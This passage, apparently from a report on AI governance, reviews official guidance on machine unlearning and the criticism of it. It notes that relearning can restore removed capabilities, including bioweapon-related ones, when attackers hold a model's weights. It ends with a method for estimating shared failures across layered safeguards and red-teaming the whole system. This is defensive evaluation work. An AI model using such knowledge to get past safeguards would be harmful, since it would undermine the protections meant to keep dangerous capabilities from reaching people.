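Other official advice has been more hopeful about unlearning. According to the interim international report on AI safety for the 2024 Seoul summit, unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", including some that could help people make biological weapons. Bogen and colleagues quote this passage as an example of expecting too much from unlearning. The relearning experiments support their criticism where attackers have the model's weights. The report's claim is easier to defend for a hosted model, where suppressing a capability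 may be enough.

Guidance also differs on what to do when a model reproduces a fact a company has erased from its records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes output filtering as the only remedy regulators have accepted so far. The European Data Protection Board's test for an anonymous model is stricter.

Security guidance contains little about unlearning, probably in part because there is no agreed way to check it. In *Unlearning Imperative*, Kang, Bui and colleagues (2025) found no widely accepted standard for measuring, verifying or guaranteeing unlearning in language models.

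Security advice often recommends several layers without explaining how to tell whether they fail on the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed criticize the research literature for the same omission. A company can get a first estimate of these shared failures by sending the same test requests through each layer separately and counting those that get past all of them. It then needs people to attack the complete system, because they may find requests that the test set doesn't include.
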